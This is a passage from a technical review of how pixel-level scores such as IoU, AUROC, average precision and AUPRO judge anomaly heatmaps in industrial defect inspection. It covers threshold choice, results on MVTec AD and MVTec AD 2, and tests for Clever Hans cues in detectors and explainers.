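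At a threshold *t*, a heatmap marks the pixels with *A*(*p*) > *t*. The defective pixels it marks are true positives (TP), and those it misses are false negatives (FN). The normal pixels it marks are false positives (FP), and the rest are true negatives (TN). Three ratios follow from these counts:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of defective pixels that the heatmap marks
- false-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal pixels that it marks
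- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of marked pixels that are defective

IoU counts both kinds of error:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Intersection over union (IoU) is high only when the marked region and the defect mask nearly coincide. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so a large undamaged background cannot raise the score. The F1 score, which some benchmarks use instead, is 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank a pair of marked regions in the same order.

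Pixel AUROC needs no threshold. Lowering *t* step by step raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and plotting one against the other gives the ROC curve. The score is the area under the curve:

AUROC = ∫ recall d(FPR), for FPR from 0 to 1

Pixel-level AUROC is the chance that a random defective pixel scores above a random normal one. A heatmap does well if it ranks most defective pixels above most normal ones, even when the small fraction of normal pixels it ranks too high outnumbers the defective pixels.

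Average precision (AP) also covers all thresholds, but it uses precision:

AP = Σ (*Rₙ* − *Rₙ*₋₁) *Pₙ*

Here *Rₙ* and *Pₙ* are the recall and precision at the *n*-th threshold, counting down from the highest. The score is high only if nearly all the top-ranked pixels are defective. A heatmap of random numbers has an AUROC of 0.5, but its average precision (AP) is about equal to the share of defective pixels, which is 0.027 across the MVTec AD test images. AP values from datasets with different shares of defective pixels are therefore not directly comparable.

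AUPRO starts from the per-region overlap (PRO). If the masks contain *N* connected regions *C*₁ to *C_N*, and *P* is the set of marked pixels,

PRO = (1/*N*) Σ |*P* ∩ *Cₖ*| / |*Cₖ*|

AUPRO is the area under the curve of PRO against the false-positive rate, up to a limit *L*, divided by *L* so that the best value is 1. It gives small and large defects the same weight. Bergmann and colleagues note that precision and IoU are hard to calculate per region, because a false positive does not belong to any particular defect. AUPRO counts false positives only through the rate on the horizontal axis.

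### A worked example

An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels. If 2.7% of them are defective, that makes 1,770 defective pixels and 63,766 normal ones. Suppose that at some threshold a heatmap marks 90% of the defective pixels and 5% of the normal ones. The counts are then:

- TP = 0.90 × 1,770 = 1,593
- FN = 177
- FP = 0.05 × 63,766 = 3,188

On a ROC plot, a recall of 0.90 at a false-positive rate of 0.05 is close to the ideal corner. But precision is only 1,593 / 4,781, or 33%, so two out of three marked pixels show undamaged material. The IoU is 1,593 / 4,958, or 32%. Normal pixels outnumber defective ones by 36 to 1, so 5% of them cover 1.8 times the area of the defect.

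To compare all the scores, suppose the heatmap has only two values, a high one for the marked pixels and a low one for the rest:

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Pixel AUROC | 0.925 |
| F1 | 0.49 |
| IoU | 0.32 |
| Average precision | 0.30 |

PRO depends on how the defective pixels are grouped. If they form one region, PRO at this threshold is 0.90. If they form a stain of 1,593 pixels and three specks of 59 pixels each, and the heatmap covers the stain but none of the specks, PRO is 0.25. The values in the table would be the same in both cases.

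### How the false-positive limit changes a ranking

A false-positive rate of 30% in this image would mean 19,130 wrongly marked pixels, eleven times the area of the defect. Bergmann and colleagues show a metal nut where the marked region is already useless at that rate, yet 30% is a common limit for AUPRO. In their 2021 comparison of seven detectors, they tried several limits. The table gives AUPRO for five of the detectors, with the rank among all seven in brackets.

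| Detector | Full range | 30% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student–teacher | 0.974 (1) | 0.924 (1) | 0.734 (1) | 0.432 (1) |
| Feature dictionary | 0.931 (2) | 0.803 (2) | 0.459 (3) | 0.201 (4) |
| Texture inspection | 0.890 (3) | 0.741 (3) | 0.488 (2) | 0.263 (2) |
| Autoencoder, pixel error | 0.838 (5) | 0.632 (4) | 0.372 (4) | 0.218 (3) |
| Autoencoder, structural error | 0.840 (4) | 0.617 (5) | 0.279 (6) | 0.075 (7) |

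The feature dictionary ranks second over the full range and fourth at 1%. This method describes patches of 128 by 128 pixels with a pretrained network and measures how far each description lies from its nearest match among 50 stored descriptions of good patches. It takes a patch only every eight pixels, so its anomaly maps are coarse and tend to mark some of the surroundings along with the right area. This lowers the score little under a lenient limit and a lot under a strict one, which probably explains the drop in rank, though Bergmann and colleagues did not test this. The texture inspection model, an older statistical method that works with windows of 7 by 7 pixels, overtakes it at 5%.

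The student–teacher method scored highest at every limit, but its AUPRO at 1% was less than half its value over the full range. For the autoencoder with structural error, AUPRO at 1% was one eleventh of the full-range value. Bergmann and colleagues advise choosing the limit to suit the application and prefer a small one where false alarms are costly.

### Thresholds for an explainer's heatmap

IoU requires a threshold, and an explainer's heatmap has no obvious one. A detector's threshold can be set from its scores on good parts. Grad-CAM's heatmap values depend on the size of the gradients, Rollout's add up to 1 over all tokens, and RISE's are average confidences. A threshold that suits one explainer may therefore mark none or all of another's heatmap.

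The simplest rule is a fixed threshold such as 0.5. In the earlier example of a chipped tile, RISE gave the chip 0.9 and the rest of the tile 0.55, so a threshold of 0.5 marks the whole image. Researchers therefore usually rescale each heatmap first, so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The threshold then marks only the chip. But if one stray pixel scored 3.0, the chip's rescaled value would be 0.14 and the threshold would mark only the stray pixel. Rescaling also gives every heatmap that isn't flat a maximum of 1, including the heatmaps of flawless parts, so the threshold marks a defect in those too.

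Another rule marks the same share *q* of the pixels in every image, for example the top 5%. Stray pixels then hardly matter, and every explainer marks an equal area, which makes comparisons fairer. But the rule limits the IoU. If the defect covers a share *f* of the image and *f* is smaller than *q*, the overlap can't exceed *f* and the union can't be smaller than *q*, so

IoU ≤ *f* / *q*

If *q* is smaller than *f*, the limit is *q* / *f* by the same argument. For a defect that covers 2.7% of the image, the highest possible values are:

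| Share of pixels marked | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 |
| 2.7% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.14 |

An IoU of 0.13 with the top 20% marked is therefore almost perfect, whereas the same IoU with the top 3% marked is poor. For a small crack covering 0.2% of the image, marking 5% limits the IoU to 0.04. The average IoU over many images thus depends heavily on the size of the defects. Networks tested on the same images with the same *q* have the same limits, so one can still rank them, but the differences between good and mediocre heatmaps become very small. Under a fixed threshold, even the limits differ, because a diffuse heatmap marks more pixels than a concentrated one.

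A third rule is to try many thresholds on each image and keep the one with the highest IoU. Finding that threshold requires the mask, which nobody has for a new part on a production line. Suppose a heatmap scores the defect in one photograph 0.8 and the background 0.5, while in another it scores the defect 0.4 and the background 0.1. With the best threshold for each image, say 0.6 and 0.2, both IoUs are 1. No single threshold works for both, because 0.6 misses the second defect completely and 0.2 marks the whole first photograph as defective.

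Choosing the best threshold for each image also gives useless heatmaps some credit. Marking the whole image always yields an IoU of *f*, so even a random heatmap scores at least 0.30 on a defect that covers 30% of the image. The score is best read as an upper bound on what the heatmap could achieve. Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, raise a similar objection to a detector score that depends on the threshold with the best F1. They call the problem hindsight bias because finding that threshold requires labelled anomalies.

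"Percentile threshold" can mean a percentile of the scores on good parts or a percentile of the pixels in each test image, which are different rules. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) takes the 95th percentile of the scores on set-aside good training images and multiplies it by 1.3 to 1.5. This worked better in the paper's tests than the 99th percentile without a multiplier. *SuperADD*'s rule can mark nothing on a good part, but it still fails on some images. In one photograph of sheet metal, the anomaly map showed a whole scratch, but only part of it exceeded the threshold.

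The rule works badly for explainers because it assumes that a given score means the same thing in every image. A heatmap for a confident prediction may have larger values than one for a doubtful prediction, whatever the size of the defect. Pooling the pixels of all test images, as detector benchmarks do for AUROC and average precision, relies on the same assumption. In the example with two photographs, each heatmap has a pixel AUROC of 1 on its own. If the two defects are the same size, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the second defect scores below the background of the first photograph. Such a mismatch between images is a real fault in a detector, but for an explainer it is usually fairer to score each image separately and average the results.

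### Why a correct explanation can miss the mask

Even with a good threshold, a heatmap that shows exactly what a network relies on may match the mask poorly, for at least four reasons.

Some masks cover the place where a missing part should be. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a recent detector that rebuilds the normal features of an image and scores the differences. It ranked defective transistors above good ones almost perfectly, with an image AUROC of 99.7%, but its AUPRO for transistors was 79.7%, the lowest of the 15 categories and far below the average of 95.0%. The transistor masks include the expected position of missing and bent leads, which probably accounts for part of this gap. Such masks can't be the only cause of low scores, since the next lowest category was tile (88.4%), a texture with no parts that could be missing.

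Generous mask borders lower IoU most for thin defects. Suppose a crack is 400 pixels long and 4 pixels wide, and its mask extends two pixels beyond it on every side. The crack covers 1,600 pixels and the mask 3,232, so a heatmap that marks exactly the crack has an IoU of 0.50. For a stain of 200 by 200 pixels with the same border, the IoU would be 0.96.

A network may also need only part of the defect. In the earlier example of scratched wood, it relied on the ragged left end of the scratch, 800 of 4,800 defective pixels. If a heatmap gives those pixels a high value and all others the same low value, every marked pixel is defective, so precision is 1. The average precision is only 0.17, the same as the IoU, and the pixel AUROC is 0.58, barely better than chance. All three scores are lower because the heatmap leaves out defective pixels, even though the network did not need them.

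The fourth reason is Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which limited the IoU to about 0.06 for a thin scratch. Detectors have a milder version of this problem because their maps blur at the edges of a defect. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) measured this blur for a detector that redraws images with a diffusion model. The detector flagged 48% of the normal pixels within eight pixels of a defect, at a threshold that flagged 1% of those further away. Leaving these nearby pixels out of the ranking raised average precision from 76.8% to 88.9%, so blurred edges caused about half of the shortfall from 100%.

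One can estimate the best IoU that Grad-CAM could achieve on an 8 by 8 grid without running a network, by averaging the mask over the grid's cells, enlarging the result to full size and scoring it like a heatmap. If this estimate is as low as Grad-CAM's actual IoU, the low IoU is little evidence about the quality of the explainer.

### An earlier test on steel plates

Some researchers use the energy-based pointing game, which divides the sum of the heatmap values inside the mask by the sum over the whole image. This score does not penalise a heatmap for leaving out part of the defect. The heatmap of the ragged end of the scratch, with the low value set to zero, would score 1, the maximum.

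Lorentz, Aouada and colleagues, in *Explaining Defect Detection with Saliency Maps*, adapted this score for inspection ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap). Their objection to the original was that a highlight just beside a defect costs as much as one at the other end of the plate, although the near one still directs an inspector to the right place. They therefore weight each value outside the mask by its distance from the defect:

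score = *I* / (*I* + *O*)

where *I* is the sum of *A*(*p*) inside the mask, and *O* is the sum of *A*(*p*) × *d*(*p*) outside it. The weight *d*(*p*) is the distance from *p* to the nearest defective pixel, divided by the image diagonal. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels the diagonal is 362 pixels. If 60% of the heatmap's total lies inside the mask and 40% lies 20 pixels away, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 20/362) = 0.96. If the 40% lies 200 pixels away, the score is 0.73. The original version gives 0.60 in both cases.

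They used photographs from a competition set up by the steel company Severstal, with the defect areas marked. They cut the long images into about 35,000 patches of 256 by 256 pixels, 54% of them without defects, and trained a ResNet-18 to recognise four kinds of defect and flawless steel. The network classified 89% of the validation patches correctly. To compare explainers, they used only the 1,984 validation patches that contained a defect and that the network classified with at least 90% confidence. They left out less confident predictions because, they argue, these give fuzzy heatmaps, so the results apply to the easier cases.

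The explainers were Grad-CAM, two of its relatives and three methods based on the gradient of the class score with respect to the input pixels. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the image, and DeepLift compares the image with a reference image. The comparison left out methods that mask the image many times, such as RISE, because they are too slow for a small computer on a production line. The table gives the median scores.

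| Explainer | Negative values kept | Negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad, 100 copies | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Score-CAM | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DeepLift, all-zero reference | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Plain gradient | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepLift, blurred reference | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Lorentz and colleagues write that DeepLift with the all-zero reference had the highest median, but it ranks fifth in their own list of medians. The treatment of negative values also changes the ranking: SmoothGrad does worse than the plain gradient when they are kept and much better when they are set to zero. DeepLift's results also differ greatly between an all-zero and a blurred reference, much as the deletion test's results depend on the choice of fill.

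The distance weighting makes the scores look high. Suppose a defect covers 20% of a patch and the other pixels are on average 50 pixels away from it. A flat heatmap would then score 0.64, close to the 0.68 of the plain gradient. Lorentz and colleagues list no score for a flat heatmap, so it is hard to tell how much of Grad-CAM's 0.83 reflects good localisation. The weighting also favours Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid blurs the heatmap by a few dozen pixels around a defect. This blur lowers the score very little but would lower IoU a lot. The study shows that Grad-CAM usually directs an inspector to the right part of a steel plate, which is a weaker result than outlining the defect.

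### Near-perfect scores on MVTec AD

Detectors score close to the maximum pixel AUROC on MVTec AD. Zhang and Du list five recent detectors with values between 98.6% and 99.3%, and argue that such numbers wrongly suggest that pixel-level defect detection is solved. Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, point out that normal pixels dominate the score, as in the worked example, so it can stay high even when the map locates defects poorly. They therefore treat AUPRO as their main measure of localisation.

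Zhang prefers average precision because defective pixels are rare. The figures below are percentages on MVTec AD for detectors that handle all 15 categories with one model. Zhang collected them from several publications.

| Detector | Pixel AUROC | AUPRO, 30% limit | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTSeg | 93.1 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
| UniAD | 96.8 | 90.7 | 43.4 |
| Dinomaly | 98.4 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
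| INP-Former | 98.5 | 94.9 | 71.0 |
| SurvAD | 99.0 | 96.2 | 80.7 |

UniAD and Dinomaly differ by 1.6 points on pixel AUROC but by 26 points on average precision. DeSTSeg is far behind UniAD on AUPRO but 11 points ahead on average precision, so which of the two looks better depends on the score used.

A stricter false-positive-rate limit for AUPRO also spreads out the detectors' scores and changes their ranking. Zhang and Du scored ten detectors on MVTec AD. Pixel AUROC ranged only from 0.947 to 0.985, while AUPRO with a 5% limit ranged from 0.58 to 0.79. PatchCore ranked second on pixel AUROC, third on AUPRO with a 30% limit and sixth with a 5% limit. A version of EfficientAD, a detector built for speed, ranked eighth, fifth and second on the same three metrics.

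Zhang and Du also criticise AUPRO. They object that very low false-positive rates correspond to very high thresholds, at which a detector misses much of each defect, and that a factory cannot calculate the rate without labelled pixels. They also care about how easy it is to set a threshold. A detector that gives all normal pixels 0.10 and all defective ones 0.11 has a pixel AUROC of 1, and so does one that gives them 0.10 and 0.90, but the second leaves far more room for error in setting the threshold. Their alternative, Bounded AUKS, averages recall minus false-positive rate over a range of thresholds. The range starts somewhat above the median score of normal pixels and ends where only about 1% of normal pixels should score higher.

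The main evidence for the new score is that it matches how the maps look. On the grid category, the detectors Dinomaly and UniNet had almost the same pixel AUROC, and UniNet had the higher AUPRO at both limits. Dinomaly's maps had less background clutter, and its Bounded AUKS was higher (0.94 against 0.91). A few hand-picked comparisons are weak grounds for replacing a score, but in this example two established scores were higher for the detector with the messier maps.

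Results are also hard to compare when researchers calculate scores differently. *ADer* (2024), a benchmark of 15 detectors, warns that differences in training length, image resolution and metrics lead to wrong conclusions. MVTec publishes official evaluation code for this reason, but many researchers use their own. Liang and Osorio Rivera first scored some maps with the code released for INP-Former and others with a separate script for the 5% limit, and found that the results were not comparable between tables. They then rescored the same maps with MVTec's official implementation at both limits.

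Cropping is another source of differences. For MVTec AD, INP-Former's standard settings shrink each photograph to 448 by 448 pixels and keep only the central 392 by 392, which is 77% of the area. A detector that must score the whole photograph faces a different task. Input size also affects the scores. When Liang and Osorio Rivera raised PatchCore's input size from 224 to 448 pixels before cropping, AUPRO rose from 92.1% to 95.0%, while image AUROC rose only from 99.2% to 99.7%.

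### MVTec AD 2

Heckler-Kram and colleagues argue that the leading detectors are now so close on MVTec AD that chance variation between training runs makes them hard to rank. Its successor, MVTec AD 2, has more than 8,000 images of eight new products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some are transparent or overlap, some vary a great deal even when flawless, and the lighting changes between images. MVTec publishes the masks for some of the test images and scores results on the rest through a server, so researchers can't tune thresholds on the hidden masks.

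*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition based on the server. Participants could submit only twice a week. The competition ranked entries by F1 after thresholding, calculated for each product over all its test pixels at once, so teams had to commit to thresholds as well as produce good maps. The best established detector had scored 21.8% on hidden images with the same lighting as the training images. The winning entry scored 53.8% on those images and 51.4% on a set that also included new lighting. PatchCore scored only 3.7%, although its AUPRO with a 5% limit on the same kind of images was between 29% and 42%, depending on the input size. Poor thresholds probably explain much of that gap.

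In May 2026, Roming and colleagues reported averages of 57.4% and 54.4% on the same two sets, using one configuration for all eight products. F1 varied widely by product. On the images with familiar lighting, it was 88.5% for fabric, 26.4% for wall plugs and 11.6% for cans, and with mixed lighting it fell to 0.4% for cans. People can barely see some of the defects on the cans. The detector also often failed to detect very thin scratches and missing parts, such as a piece broken off a wall plug. It had less trouble with small defects on rice and walnuts, so size alone does not explain the failures.

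INP-Former shows how little a good result on MVTec AD may indicate about the newer set. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained it on each dataset and obtained these percentages, using the public test images for MVTec AD 2:

| Score | MVTec AD | MVTec AD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image AUROC | 99.7 | 63.4 |
| Pixel AUROC | 98.5 | 88.0 |
| AUPRO, 30% limit | 95.0 | 54.9 |
| AUPRO, 5% limit | not reported | 26.7 |

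Pixel AUROC was still 88% on MVTec AD 2, where the detector could hardly separate defective images from good ones.

The best setting for INP-Former also changed on MVTec AD 2. The model summarises the normal content of each image in a small number of learned "prototypes", six by default. On MVTec AD, six prototypes gave an AUPRO of 95.0% and one gave 92.2%, with a 30% limit. On MVTec AD 2, one prototype gave 57.4% and six gave 54.9%. One prototype also scored higher on both hidden sets, by 2.6 and 5.5 points with a 5% limit. Liang and Osorio Rivera used a single training run per setting on MVTec AD 2 and could not explain the reversal, but a quirk of the public images is an unlikely cause because the hidden sets showed the same result.

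## Checking that a detector responds to the defect and not to something else

A detector can reject defective parts because of something other than their defects. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but got his correct answers from unintended gestures by his trainer or other people nearby.

Image AUROC can't show whether a detector responds to the defect or to an accidental cue, because it depends only on how the detector ranks images, not on which pixels raised the scores. The problem may appear later, when a factory changes a lamp or a camera and the cue disappears. Because MVTec AD includes defect masks, researchers can check for the problem earlier by comparing the detector's heatmaps with the masks.

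### Three detectors on MVTec AD

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, knew of no earlier study of the effect in anomaly detectors. They trained three kinds of detector on each MVTec AD category:

- Kernel density estimation (KDE) compares the pixels of a new photograph with those of every good training photograph. The anomaly score is a soft minimum of the squared distances, so the closest training photographs count most.
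- The autoencoder's score is its total squared reconstruction error.
- The deep one-class network feeds the photograph through VGG-16, a network pretrained for classification, and rescales the resulting 4,096 features. The score is the squared distance of these features from the origin.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score and works backwards through the model, dividing each value among the inputs that produced it. For KDE, LRP assigns most of the score to the closest training photographs, then divides each photograph's share among the pixels in proportion to the squared difference at each pixel. For the autoencoder, the result is the map of squared reconstruction errors. For the deep network, LRP passes the score back through all the layers of VGG-16.

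Kauffmann and colleagues then defined

Clever Hans score = image AUROC − similarity of heatmap and mask

with both terms as percentages. The similarity is the cosine similarity

Σ *A*(*p*) *G*(*p*) / (√Σ *A*(*p*)² × √Σ *G*(*p*)²)

which is 1 if the heatmap has one constant value inside the mask and zero outside, and 0 if the two don't overlap. In the table, the similarity is the AUROC minus the Clever Hans score.

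| Detector and category | Image AUROC | Clever Hans score | Similarity | What the example heatmap highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE, wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 | The grain, far more than the small holes |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 | Fine detail near the edge, although a large contamination lies in the centre |
| Deep one-class, toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 | No example given |
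| Deep one-class, zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 | The border between fabric and white background, more than the open teeth |

These are among the highest Clever Hans scores, and KDE and the autoencoder did unusually well in these categories. Averaged over all 15 categories, the image AUROC was about 64 for KDE, 63 for the autoencoder and 88 for the deep network. On carpet, KDE scored 34.8, which is worse than guessing.

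### Why Kauffmann and colleagues blame the models

A classifier usually learns a Clever Hans strategy from its data, for example when a photographer's logo appears mostly on pictures of one class. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that an anomaly detector's structure alone can cause the same effect, even with plenty of training data. Their main reason is that each kind of detector failed in its own typical way, which they could trace to how it computes its score.

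For KDE, the explanation is mathematical. Let *d*ⱼ be the squared distance from the new image *x* to training image *j*, and *d̄* the average of these distances over *N* training images. The score is

*s* = *d̄* − (1/γ) log Σ exp(−γ(*d*ⱼ − *d̄*))

where γ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. With tens of thousands of pixels, the distances tend to be nearly equal, so every exponent is close to zero and the sum is close to *N*. The score then reduces to *d̄* minus a constant. Since *d̄* is the squared distance from *x* to the average training image plus another constant, KDE in effect measures how far a photograph is from the average photograph.

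Wood grain varies from plank to plank, so every plank differs from the average. Suppose the grain makes 10,000 pixels differ from the average by 30 grey levels, and a hole makes 500 pixels differ by 40. If the score is the sum of squared differences, the grain adds 10,000 × 900 = 9,000,000 and the hole adds 500 × 1,600 = 800,000, or about 8% of the total.

The autoencoder's errors depend on what it can reconstruct. On the bottle, it reconstructed the contamination better than some normal detail near the edge, so the normal detail had the larger error. The deep network uses features that VGG-16 learned for classification. These suppress some kinds of variation by design, so a defect that shows up mainly as such variation adds little to the score.

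Kauffmann and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by combining the three detectors. They standardised each detector's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training images, then averaged them. The combined detector had a lower AUROC than the deep network alone but ranked first on AUROC and the Clever Hans score together. Its heatmaps overlapped the defects more often, though they were still fairly far from the masks. Whether the combination is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to the heatmaps.

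### What a low similarity can hide

A poor detector can still get a substantial Clever Hans score. A detector that guesses and whose heatmap misses every defect scores 50. KDE's score on zipper, 53.7, is one of its higher ones, but its AUROC there is only 61.4, which is not much better than chance.

The cosine similarity can also be low for a detector that uses the defect. In the earlier example of scratched wood, a heatmap showing exactly the ragged end that the network used has a similarity of √(800/4,800), or 0.41. If the network's AUROC were 100, its Clever Hans score would be 59, close to that of KDE on wood. A completely flat heatmap has a similarity of 0.20 when the defect covers 4% of the image, about the same as the deep network's value for toothbrush.

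A heatmap of the whole score may also fail to show what separates good parts from defective ones. In the wood grain example, the heatmap's similarity to the mask would be about 0.37. But if the grain added roughly 9,000,000 to every plank's score, varying by only about 200,000, the extra 800,000 from the hole would still raise the scores of nearly all defective planks above those of the good ones. The detector would depend on the hole to separate them, even though the grain contributed 92% of a defective plank's score.

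Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain the wood result differently in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, concluding that the grain must happen to correlate with the defects in the test images, which would be a fault in the data. One could check this by summing each image's heatmap outside the mask and testing whether that sum alone separates defective planks from good ones. If it does, the grain is a spurious cue; otherwise it is only a large background term.

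Ruff and colleagues changed KDE so that it in effect blurred the photographs horizontally, which weakens the vertical grain. The average similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.38, and the AUROC fell from 94.7 to 87. They consider 87 the more realistic estimate of how well KDE would do on new wood. However, a horizontal blur also weakens narrow defects, which may explain part of the fall in AUROC.

### Hazelnuts and screws

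In *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) looked at individual images. They trained a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder that learns to make its reconstructions hard to distinguish from real photographs, on 128 by 128 pixel images of defect-free hazelnuts and screws. They scored each image by its largest pixel error.

| | Hazelnut | Screw |
|---|---|---|
| Good parts accepted | 37 of 40 | 31 of 41 |
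| Defective parts rejected | 62 of 70 | 97 of 119 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always answering "defective" | 64% | 74% |

Rashid and colleagues chose the threshold on these same test images by maximising the geometric mean of the rates in the first two rows. The accuracies are therefore biased upward, and the one for screws is only six percentage points higher than rejecting every part would give.

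Rashid and colleagues used two explainers, LIME and SHAP. LIME divides an image into segments of similar colour, hides random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the results, using each segment's coefficient as its score. SHAP scores a region by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change the region causes over every possible order of adding the regions. The version of SHAP they used cuts the image into progressively smaller regions instead of starting from fixed segments.

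SHAP and LIME normally explain the output of a classifier. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* had already adapted SHAP to reconstruction errors in 2019. To adapt LIME, Rashid and colleagues replaced the hidden image segments with the VAE-GAN's reconstruction and measured the mean squared difference between the original and altered images. They made 5,000 altered images for each explanation.

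Rashid and colleagues scored each heatmap by its IoU with the mask at the best threshold for that image. Some detected defects still had a very low IoU. In four screws that the detector correctly rejected, the highest heatmap values lay in areas without a defect. On one of these screws, both explainers gave low scores to the damaged part of the thread. One hazelnut had a cut in its shell, but the heatmaps highlighted the top of the nut, which the VAE-GAN had reconstructed badly. Rashid and colleagues infer that the detector may have rejected some parts for the wrong reason.

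Their use of LIME makes this inference weaker than it seems. The mean squared difference is zero in every visible segment, so hiding a segment adds exactly that segment's reconstruction error, whatever else is hidden. LIME therefore just adds up the pixel errors within each segment, and Shapley values for the same function would do the same for SHAP's regions. Used this way, LIME never reruns the detector on an altered image, so it can't show how the detector would react to a change.

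The heatmaps also explain the sum of squared errors, whereas the detector decides by the largest pixel error. Suppose the reconstruction of a screw is off by 30 grey levels at 150 pixels along the outline and by 100 levels at ten pixels of a scratch. The detector rejects the screw because of the scratch, which has the largest error. But the heatmap gives the outline a higher score, because its squared errors add up to 135,000, compared with 100,000 for the scratch. A direct check would be to look up where the largest pixel error lies.

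LIME's segments can also be too coarse for small defects. With 100 segments, an average segment covers 164 of the 16,384 pixels, so marking a segment that contains a 40-pixel defect gives an IoU of only 0.24. Rashid and colleagues tested the effect of segmentation by giving LIME segments drawn using the mask. On a hazelnut with a small hole, the original heatmap highlighted the border of the nut. The new segments made the hole stand out better, although some confusion remained, so poor segments caused part of the mismatch on that hazelnut.

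*ShapBPT* (2026) presents an explainer that builds its regions from the image, and also tests it on a VAE-GAN trained on hazelnuts. It too explains the mean squared error of the anomaly map, and compares the explainer with LIME at 100, 500 and 1,000 segments.

### Wrong cue, poor explainer or incomplete mask

A heatmap and a mask can disagree for at least three reasons. The detector may use the wrong cue, the explainer may misrepresent the detector, or the mask may leave out a real sign of the defect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists four ways to find accidental cues: using explanations, measuring performance, altering the input and analysing causes. Altering the input is the most useful here, because it tests the detector without relying on an explainer.

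| Possible cause | What to replace with normal material | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector uses the wrong cue | The whole defect | The detector still rejects the part |
| The explainer is poor | The highlighted area, and separately a random area of the same size | Both change the score about equally |
| The mask leaves out a real cue | Only the highlighted pixels outside the mask | The score falls, and similar good parts lack the highlight |

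The first check, replacing the defect, also needs the reverse test: pasting the defect into a photograph of a good part to see whether the score rises. If a detector reacts to both the grain and the hole in a plank, replacing the hole may leave the score above the threshold, but pasting the hole into a good plank shows that the hole also affects the score.

The third check can't show by itself whether a detector is responding to the defect. A cut may distort the surrounding fabric beyond the edge of the mask, and a detector that responds to the distortion is responding to a real effect of the defect. But a shadow that happened to fall on the defective parts would produce the same result, so someone who knows the product has to judge what the highlighted pixels show.

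Checking a detector's heatmap is harder when the defect is a missing part. Ruff and colleagues ask how an explanation should show that something normal is absent, for example when an image that should contain a digit is entirely black. Masks that include the place of a missing part can be large, and *AnomalyJev* (2026), a method for checking written explanations of anomalies, handles them by instructing expert raters to count a stated location as correct if it overlaps the mask at all. Applied to heatmaps, this rule would accept highlights that cover only part of the mask, but it would also reward very large ones.

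### Replacing the defect in a current model

In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) ran several of these checks on Clef-flash, a Cloudflare model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question about an image. Lee gave the model the product's name but no photographs of good parts, and asked whether the part had a visible defect. The model's average image AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.924.

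A small network at the end of the model produces the answer, and its attention to the image patches looks usable as a heatmap. The pixel AUROC of this heatmap, averaged over the defective images, was 0.391, which is worse than chance. The heatmap from a different image of the same product scored 0.561, and a bright spot in the middle of every image scored 0.760. Anyone who trusted the heatmap would suspect a Clever Hans effect, meaning that the model relies on something other than the defect.

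Lee then divided each image into 8 by 8 blocks and replaced those that contained the defect with the matching blocks from the most similar good training photograph. This reversed 76.2% of the model's correct detections, while replacing the same number of random blocks elsewhere reversed 3.4%. The model therefore depended on the defective area, and the heatmap was misleading. Hiding all the image patches from the final network's attention changed no answers at the default threshold, so the attention had almost no part in the decision.

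A second heatmap, taken from the attention inside the large network that supplies the final network's inputs, has the opposite problem. It matched the mask well, with a pixel AUROC of 0.863. But when Lee replaced the blocks one at a time, the heatmap had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the effect on the answer, so the good match was not evidence that the heatmap followed the decision. The match also depended on the wording of the request. The pixel AUROC fell to 0.613 when Lee kept the image and the product name but asked whether the picture was in colour.

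At the default threshold the model detected only about 44% of the defective images, and the replacement test's 76.2% applies only to those. Pasting defects into good photographs also raised the score more than pasting in normal blocks from another photograph. However, Lee did not paste in harmless foreign marks, such as a stray label, so the model may react to anything unusual. The effect of replacing a single block varied by product, and for cable and grid it was the opposite of what was expected. The results again depended on the fill. When the single-block effects were used as a heatmap on 150 images, the pixel AUROC was 0.632 with blocks from good photographs, 0.524 with blurred blocks and 0.514 with inpainting.

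### Changing the suspected cue

Another way to test a suspected cue is to change it and leave the defect alone. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), from the Berlin group behind the 2020 study, does this. It appeared in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

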